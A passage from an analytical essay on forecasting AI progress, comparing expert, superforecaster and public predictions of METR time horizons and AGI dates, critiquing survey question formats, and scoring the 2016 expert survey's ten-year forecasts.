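| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 | 85–93 months |

The last column gives a range because the panellists named a year but not a month. An expert who held both median views, and took 2030 to mean the end of that year, would expect the record to more than double in the last eight months of 2026 and then grow by about 24% in 2027.

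The superforecasters' two answers are the closest to each other. They are consistent with expecting the horizon to grow by a fixed number of hours each month rather than a fixed percentage. Adding two hours every 8.4 months would bring the horizon to eight hours in the summer of 2028. The same calculation gives September 2028 for the experts and the spring of 2029 for the public, and both groups named years later than that.

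Also, the three groups' forecasts for December differ by only half an hour, but their dates for reaching eight hours differ by nine years. Different views about the pace of AI have little effect on a forecast over eight months, so a reader who saw only the December question would conclude that the public nearly agrees with the superforecasters.

In the HLMI surveys, people who named dates were more optimistic than those who gave probabilities, but here the named dates are the more pessimistic answers. The reading-speed experiments would predict this for nearby targets, since participants overestimated both how much they could read in a short time and how long a short text would take. Neglecting the length of the time window would also contribute to the difference if panellists forecast nearly as much growth for eight months as they would have for two years.

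### Slowdowns, medians and working days

A panellist can give both answers without contradiction if she expects progress to slow sharply. Some well-informed people did expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from roughly three times a year before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable fraction of their computing budgets.

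That slowdown is far too small to explain the experts' answers. Tripling every year means doubling every seven and a half months, about the pace their forecast for December already implies. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours to eight by October 2027. To reach eight hours only in 2030, it would have to grow several times more slowly than it did before 2024.

A panellist might also think that longer tasks are harder to reach than their length suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Part of the historical growth in time horizons came from this easy range,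 which is a decent reason to discount the long-run trend. But above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. The steps from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to eight hours should therefore be about equally hard, and the panel expected AI to make the first step in eight months.

The two medians can still be usefully compared, even though they come from separate questions and perhaps no panellist gave both 3.4 hours and 2030. Suppose each panellist expected a different but steady doubling time. Panellists with higher forecasts for December would then name earlier dates for eight hours, so the same panellist would give both medians, which would be 3.4 hours and 2027.

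Separate medians can therefore produce the gap only if some panellists expected the pace to change. A few such people would be enough only if nearly everyone else fell into two camps, one forecasting at least 3.4 hours for December and the other about two hours or less. More likely, a substantial share of the panel gave answers that imply a sharp slowdown, whether or not they had one in mind. The institute could check by calculating a doubling time from each panellist's two answers.

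Because eight hours is a working day, some forecasters may also have read the question as asking when AI will do a day of a programmer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading. METR's tasks are self-contained, have success criteria that a computer can check, and resemble what a new hire without background knowledge could do in the time. AI systems do worse on messier work.

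How much worse is in dispute, but the difference may be enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the two companies. Naam used scores on other benchmarks to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes. These ratios are rough because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Still, a panellist who had real jobs in mind could reasonably expect AI to take until well after 2027, and this would explain the public's date of 2037 better than a belief that METR's curve is about to flatten.

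### The record moved before the survey closed

On 8 May, three days before the wave ended, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

If the 80% horizon grew from 3.1 hours in May at the experts' own doubling time of 7.1 months, it would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027. Recent growth has been faster. *METR Time Horizons* gives a rate of ten times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described rapid progress but added that it was getting harder to measure. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months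 after May, it passed eight hours in early October 2026 and will be near 14 hours at the end of the year, four times the median expert forecast.

By that measure, the answers to the level question were better only in that they were less late. The panel had also underestimated progress in an earlier wave, late in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The benchmark is small, though, and 33% meant five problems out of 15.

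A forecast based on extrapolating the trend also seems to have been too low. In January, after looking at METR's doubling times, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. In early March, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten months still to go, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

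The measurements are uncertain, which affects the two questions differently. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The fit depends heavily on how the model does on very easy tasks, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that reasonable alternatives would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. METR also has to estimate how long people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

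A factor of 2.3 is about as much growth as the median expert expected between April and December. It moves the forecast date for reaching eight hours by eight or nine months if the forecaster expects a doubling every seven months, but by three or four years if they expect the slow growth implied by the 2030 answer. Dates for a fixed capability are therefore fragile when the forecaster expects slow progress, because a small change in the level then corresponds to a long time.

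### The AGI date with the doubt put back in

The same wave included the two-part AGI question, which asked whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

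The median expert's dates assume that it happens, so each of them has to be discounted by the 80% chance that it does. If p is that chance and G(t) is the probability that it has happened by year t, assuming that it does happen before 2100, the full forecast is

F(t) = p · G(t).

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
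| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall forecast reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. G(t) is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the even chance in 2057. A curve that flattens out over time would put it perhaps a year earlier. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date about seven years earlier than the same answers imply. Superforecasters gave the same 80% with a median year of 2047, so their even chance also falls later than their median year.

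The size of the correction depends strongly on how much doubt there is that AGI will come before 2100. With the same conditional years and a 90% probability that it does, AGI would reach an even chance of having arrived in 2053. With a 70% probability, it would reach an even chance around 2063, and with a probability below 50%, it would not do so this century.

Doubt like the panel's could explain roughly seven years of the 17-year HLMI gap. The half of the 2023 respondents who named years put the even chance 17 years away. If they all assumed that HLMI would arrive, and their curve has a constant hazard, adding the panel's 20% doubt moves the even chance to 24 years away. Closing the whole gap would take a doubt of one in three. AI researchers may well be more doubtful than the panel, since HLMI also covers physical tasks.

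Multiplying the two medians is a shortcut that gives the right figure for the median panellist if people who are surer that AGI will come also expect it sooner. That seems natural, but it may not hold for everyone. The date is also when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first meets the definition. LEAP is due to run for three years, so panellists had to imagine the panel that would be voting in 2050.

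### Would 23% of the panel say so, or is there a 23% chance?

An earlier question that relied on future panellists as judges caused problems for the institute. LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person around eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

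The institute asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025 the institute reported these figures as the probabilities of the two scenarios.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised both the question and the report of its results. It originally objected that even the slowest scenario requires a lot of progress, so no scenario fitted the view of a panellist who expected AI to stagnate, and that three ambitious descriptions might raise everyone's expectations. An author of the LEAP report replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that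 scenario.

The evidence on software favors the report's author. By March 2026 METR put the best model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, so the coding ability in the "slow" scenario arrived nearly five years early, at least on METR's well-defined tasks. The critic has a stronger case on robots, having pointed out that in December 2025 forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032. Neither example shows whether the three descriptions shifted anyone's answers. Testing that would require a second version of the question that includes a scenario with no progress.

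The complaint that led to a correction was about the percentages, which are predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. A panellist who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 99% sure of that share or think it only slightly more likely than not. The critic compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning.

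Under one condition the two numbers do match. If the panel were certain to be unanimous in 2030, each share would be either 0% or 100%, and a panellist who reported her average expectation would be reporting her probability. With a panel that disagrees, they come apart. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that AI progress will be spectacular, in which case 80% of the panel will call it rapid. Otherwise she expects 15% to call it rapid anyway, because people judge these things differently. Her expected share is

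0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than twice the probability she gives to spectacular progress.

The report's author at first defended the probabilities, citing research on questions settled by a group's later opinion, though he accepted that the report should explain the method. After exchanges with another forum writer, titotal, the institute changed its wording. In the corrected report, which the critic noticed on 2 December, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A few days later titotal explained the error in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025).

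The predicted vote share of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 is not a point on a cumulative distribution, so it cannot be plotted next to the HLMI curve. An official could make that mistake if it were reported as "a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030". The 2026 AGI question also leaves the verdict to the panel, but panelists give the *probability* that more than half will agree, so their answers can be used directly in the calculation above.

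LEAP has also asked about a fixed date in a way that avoids both complaints. Panellists divide 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. In the 2026 wave, experts' average probabilities for AI's impact by 2040 were 35% for level 8 (the level of electricity), 24% for level 9 (agriculture) and 11% for level 10 (the rise of humans). The other 30% went to lower levels, such as that of credit cards. Panellists who expect little from AI can choose the lower levels, and their answers are already probabilities.

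### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The unit in which people state a probability can matter even more than the options. In the same dispute, the critic cited a survey on existential risk that the institute published in 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When asked for a "1-in-X" chance and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median respondent said 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

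Both versions asked about the same event and the same year, so fixing the date does not by itself produce a stable forecast. But the second group answered in a different unit and also saw examples of rare events, and either change could have lowered their answers. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and types a small whole number has already given a fairly high estimate. The examples can push estimates down by inviting people to compare extinction with lightning strikes.

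The LEAP report's author objected that this was a problem with measuring very low probabilities and should not be confused with framing effects in general. The objection has some merit. A change of unit is unlikely to move a 50% forecast by a factor of thousands, and in percentage points the two answers are only five apart, while the two halves of the 2023 survey differed by 20 points on HLMI within 20 years.

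The ratio between the two estimates still matters when the stakes are large. In a population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government weighing the cost of a safeguard against expected deaths could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used.

Forecasts of AI timelines also include low probabilities, for the next few years. At least 15% of the researchers who gave probabilities in 2023 put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 0%. Some of them may have meant one in 300 and others one in a billion. Offering "1 in X" for answers below 1% would distinguish the two, preferably without the lightning comparison, so that any change in the answers could be attributed to the unit.

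## Forecasts that start from an earlier capability instead of a date

The three groups on the 2026 panel gave dates up to nine years apart for an eight-hour time horizon. Part of any such disagreement is about how fast AI is progressing now. Forecasters can set that part aside by starting from an earlier capability, A, instead of from today. They estimate how likely a later capability, B, is once AI can do A, and how long B will take to follow.

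If T_A and T_B are the dates on which the two capabilities arrive, and G is the gap between them, then

T_B = T_A + G.

Suppose one forecaster expects capability A in 2028, another expects it in 2038, and both expect capability B two years after A. They would give different dates for B, 2030 and 2040, but the same answer if asked for the gap between A and B, because they disagree only about A. Forecasters can also agree on the date of B and disagree about the gap. If two people both say 2035, one may expect B one year after A and the other seven years after.

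### Eighteen forecasters and a threefold speed-up

In their August 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put this form of question to 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters. A was parity with top human researchers by 2027, and B was the more-than-threefold speed-up.

The forecasts measured progress in "effective compute", which combines bigger computing budgets with better algorithms. A later model's gain over an earlier one is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the later model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency therefore counts as a fourfold gain. No single benchmark can compare models that are very far apart in capability, so forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value.

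B would happen if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Because growth compounds, tripling its speed cubes the annual growth factor. If effective compute had grown fivefold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 125-fold a year in the two-year period. That period would have to start by the beginning of 2027, which leaves almost no time between A and B.

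| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition shrank the difference between the groups from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that finding out whether AI can do month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about the speed-up.

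Nearly all of the change came from the superforecasters, though. Someone who gave both of their medians, 8% overall and 18% if the month-long milestone is reached, could put the chance of the milestone at 44% at most, because 18% of any larger probability exceeds 8%. Someone who gave both expert medians would have to think the milestone is almost certain or makes almost no difference. Possibly no expert gave both. The median of eight people's answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one person changing their mind can shift it a long way.

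Forecasters learn little from a condition they already expect to be met. METR also asked about AI exceeding human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks. Both the experts and the superforecasters agreed that this would not be very informative, and many of them already expected it to happen by 2027. A much stronger condition was a consensus among a panel of experts that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the experts making forecasts thought the speed-up was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

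Conditioning on a speed-up did not bring the two groups closer together on its effects on society. The forecasters gave probabilities for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four and the experts' were above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up raised both groups' answers by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The disagreement was partly about what the condition meant, and not about dates. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that.

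METR calls the results only suggestive, which seems right. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine-learning research. On several questions, answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing two or three people could have changed the medians.

### From a measured trend to a chain of dates

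The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) strings several such gaps together. These are its main milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete, including the best ones |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
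| Artificial superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional |

Only the Automated Coder gets its date from a measured trend. The model originally extended METR's time-horizon trend to the time horizon that the forecaster guesses is enough to replace a company's programmers. It then adjusted for slower growth in computing power, AI speeding up its own development, and the possibility that each doubling is easier than the last.

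The team later added a method that is easier to follow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder exists, and D is the doubling time, the wait is

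D · log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, the forecast for the Automated Coder is spring 2030 at an uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 at an uplift of 4.

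The date of each later milestone is the date of an earlier one plus a gap. Once AI writes all the code, a company's progress depends more on computing power for experiments and on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. How long the remaining gaps are depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires that taste. If that happens fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence could follow within months. With Lifland's estimates, better taste alone produced these ever-faster doublings in 38% of the simulations.

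In this model the gap also depends on when A arrives. The doublings shortened at least as sharply as the team had assumed for its AI 2027 scenario in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Whatever makes AI good at coding early also tends to make the next steps quick, so people who disagree about A should disagree somewhat about the gap as well. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this. He thought a late arrival might be followed by an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

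### How far the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, so its dates and gaps can be compared over time. The table shows the median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two years earlier in less than eight months, and the two men stayed about two years apart. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster recent trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward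 by about six months on a simple exponential trend, and he based it on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In April, their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. The two forecasters had also been closer on the gap than on the date. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three, and Kokotajlo described his own views on takeoff as pretty similar. According to the AI Futures Project, their forecasts for the period after the Automated Coder differ mainly in how fast they expect research taste to improve.

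One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did and TED-AI later, a disagreement that a single date would not show.

Gaps are not always this stable. The December 2025 model was a large revision in the other direction. With Lifland's median estimates, the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the earlier model behind AI 2027 to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the team had found a bug. The gap also grew, and the new model gave only a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old model's median.

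A general slowdown in AI progress also lengthens the gaps between capabilities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario, published in April 2025, has the takeoff running from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid 2029. It would start 11 months later and last about 18 months instead of 12.

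The most recent revision followed a METR study, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had put the chance of reaching that factor by November below 4%.

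The whole team now thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo previously gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so his forecast moved at least a year earlier.

Both forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption in August. Until then, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for such slowdowns, so some of the movement in their dates may come from a change in what they were forecasting.

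### The link in dispute

The November dates for TED-AI imply a strong claim about how soon it will follow a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher and a 50% chance to TED-AI by the end of 2027. Since TED-AI comes later in the chain, she must think that if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by then, there is a 50/70, or about 71%, chance that TED-AI does too.

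Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to that step. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, and its findings don't show how quickly an automated researcher would become an expert in everything else. People with long timelines usually argue that this second step will be slow because it needs data from fields outside AI research. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it closely. Someone who accepted the 70% but gave the second step a 10% chance of happening that quickly would put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 7%.

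Tadepalli also doubts the evidence about the first step, and suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Asking about each step separately distinguishes these objections, which a single question about the date of TED-AI would combine.

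### Knowing when the clock starts

A forecast of "two years after A" is useful only to people who can tell that A has happened. The test for the Automated Coder is hypothetical, since no company is going to lay off its programmers to run it. Researchers can ask people what they would give up to keep their AI tools, but the answers differ widely from other measures of the same thing. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic staff reported in informal emoji polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

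Outside measurements are also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

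Even a threshold that a company writes for itself can be hard to date. Anthropic said in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed an early warning threshold. If the expected gap is only a few months, a disagreement this large about the starting date could span most of it.

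The starting capability can also be defined differently from one forecast to the next. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* started from a "superhuman coder", which had to work 30 times as fast as humans and use so little computing power that a company could run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its total. The Automated Coder is an easier target, and the November update concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher instead.

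### Adding up the links

Converting these forecasts to calendar dates requires adding the gaps to the date of A, but the median of the total is generally not the sum of the medians. Suppose A has a constant hazard and a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and B has the same hazard once A has arrived. The two medians add up to ten years, but B does not reach a 50% chance of having arrived until about 12 years from now. This is because each wait can exceed its median by much more than five years but can fall short of it by at most five. Adding up the typical length of each step therefore tends to give a date that is too early.

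The errors also add up. If a forecaster is typically off by six months on each of three gaps, and the errors are unrelated, her total will typically be off by about ten months. If the errors share a cause, such as too much faith in automated research, they all go in the same direction and add up to 18 months. Shared errors are more likely here, because every gap estimate in the AI Futures Project's forecast relies on assumptions about how fast AI can improve AI.

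Conditional forecasts are also slow to resolve. Nobody can check a forecast of the gap until A has happened, and forecasts that assume AI will match top researchers by the pilot's deadline can never be scored if it does not.

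## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Unlike most forecasts of a gap between capabilities, the 2016 survey's ten-year forecasts have come due, in May and June 2026. Nobody seems to have published a ten-year scoring of its 32 narrow tasks, but the medians on AI Impacts' results page are enough for a rough one.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of a set of probabilities. If p is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, each forecast scores

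(p − o)²,

and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

The respondents asked about fixed years gave AI a 25% chance of being able to write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade within ten years. Those asked about fixed probabilities put the 50% mark at seven years and the 90% mark at fifteen, and linear interpolation gives 65% at ten. AI could write such an essay well before 2026, so the squared error is 0.56 for the first group and 0.12 for the second.

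### A first score after five and a half years

Levermore (2023) scored the same 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded lab could do it in less than a year, so he compared the forecasts for the five-and-a-half-year mark with what labs had publicly shown by February 2023. He could use only the answers from respondents who were given fixed probabilities, because the earliest date given to the other half was still three years away.

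He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine. The Brier score was 0.21. About 70% of the total error came from six tasks that AI could already do but that the scoring treated as 10% likely. These were transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, explaining its own moves in games, rendering a filmed scene from a new angle and two kinds of question answering. He found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

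Levermore also scored the forecasts with every date moved later or earlier. This is relevant to question format because the fixed-years half behaves roughly like a group whose dates have been stretched. He reports worse scores for every shift, up to 0.27 for dates 1.5 times as far away and 0.29 for dates 1.5 times as close. But applying his scoring rule to his published table reproduces the 0.21 for the original dates and gives only 0.23 to 0.25 for the four shifted versions. The score changes too little with these shifts to show much about which group's dates were better.

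Changing the verdict on a single task can also move the score. According to Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a repost of the analysis, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21. The forecast for one of them, beating the best StarCraft players, was 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. The whole change therefore came from the other task, explaining game moves. Its forecast was 10%, so reversing the verdict raised its error from 0.01 to 0.81.

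### The same tasks at ten years

A ten-year score requires new judgments on the 22 tasks that Levermore marked as not yet feasible. Some are easy to judge. AI now translates as well as an untrained bilingual person and writes good school essays. It reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, so the Putnam competition for undergraduates should count too. Reading aloud like a voice actor, answering a bank's phones and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it are more debatable, though many people would accept all three. Judging the rest is guesswork, especially because the survey asked what a lab *could* build within a year if it chose to, and few labs are still interested in tasks such as Atari games.

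The table gives the score under three sets of verdicts rather than settling every case. For the fixed-probabilities half, it uses probabilities read from straight lines between the medians, or 90% for any task whose 90% date has passed.

| Tasks counted as feasible by mid-2026 | Number | Fixed-probabilities half | Fixed-years half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those Levermore accepted in 2023 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
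| Those and the six above | 16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Four more that a generous judge might accept | 20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The four extra tasks are translating a language learned from subtitled films, playing an unfamiliar computer game after 10 minutes of practice, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

Which half forecast better depends on how strictly the outcomes are judged. The fixed-years half scores clearly better under strict judgments and clearly worse under generous ones. Under the middle set of judgments, the two halves tie, and both score slightly worse than someone who had answered 50% to every question.

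Adding up the ten-year probabilities shows why. The fixed-probabilities half expected AI to manage about 18 tasks, and the fixed-years half expected about 13. The fixed-probabilities half looks good if the true number is near 18, and the fixed-years half looks good if it is near 13. The middle set of verdicts has 16, about midway between the two.

The verdict on a task affects the comparison between the two halves only to the extent that their forecasts differed. Changing a verdict from "not feasible" to "feasible" changes the squared error of a forecast p from p² to (1 − p)², a difference of 1 − 2p. If the two halves gave p and q, the difference between their total squared errors therefore changes by 2(p − q). For phone banking, at 90% against 40%, that is a full point, but for reading aloud, at 50% from both halves, it is zero. A careful panel of judges could skip most of the list and focus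 on phone banking, Atari, school essays, laundry and learning Go from few games.

None of this is precise, since some of the medians rest on only about a dozen people.

### Why early arrivals flatter early dates

Checking which forecast came closer to the year a capability arrived is a more direct way to score dates, but it is biased towards whichever format gives earlier dates.

Suppose that the fixed-years half of the 2023 survey is exactly right about 100 milestones, each with a constant hazard and an even chance of arriving within 34 years. The fixed-probabilities half puts the even chance at 17 years for each. After ten years, about 18 of the milestones will have arrived, all of them closer to 17 years than to 34. A scorer who marks only these arrivals will favor the fixed-probabilities half every time, even though the fixed-years half was right, because the scoring leaves out the roughly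 82 milestones that have not yet arrived.

About 33 of the 100 milestones should have arrived within ten years if the midpoint is 17 years, and about 18 if it is 34 years. Counting how many arrived can therefore test the two forecasts, as long as the total includes the milestones that did not arrive.

The same method works for named dates once they have passed. Of the tasks given a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, about nine in ten should be feasible after ten years. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities half gave a median answer of exactly ten years for one of the three probabilities on 24 of the 32 tasks, so these forecasts can be checked without interpolation. The range in the last column runs from Levermore's verdicts to the generous ones.

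| Fixed-probabilities half's answer for ten years | Number of tasks | Fixed-years half's average answer for the same tasks | Feasible by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% | none clearly |
| 50% | 15 | 42% | 6 to 10 |
| 90% | 6 | 51% | 2 to 4 |

In the 50% row, the researchers who named years did well. Their forecasts implied seven or eight successes and the average forecast from the half given fixed years implied about six, both of which are within the range.

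The forecasts in the 90% row did badly. Five or all six of the tasks should have been achieved. AI can clearly sort long lists and answer factual questions, and can probably do phone banking, but it is not clear that robots can fold laundry as fast as a shop worker or that anyone has met the StarCraft and Atari conditions. The fixed-years half gave these six tasks an average probability of 51%, which implies about three successes. Adding the three tasks with 90% dates before 2026 gives a similar result. AI can group unfamiliar images and win at poker, but the best human players of Angry Birds may still be ahead.

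Overly narrow ranges like those in the laboratory experiments would produce this pattern. On this evidence, the fixed-probabilities format gave a decent date for a 50% chance but a poor one for a 90% chance. An official who needs to know when something is almost sure to have happened should probably use the fixed-years answers or move the 90% dates considerably later.

### A mathematics problem due in 2050

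The most striking miss in the surveys concerns mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this happening by 2050, a later date than for any of the other 38 tasks.

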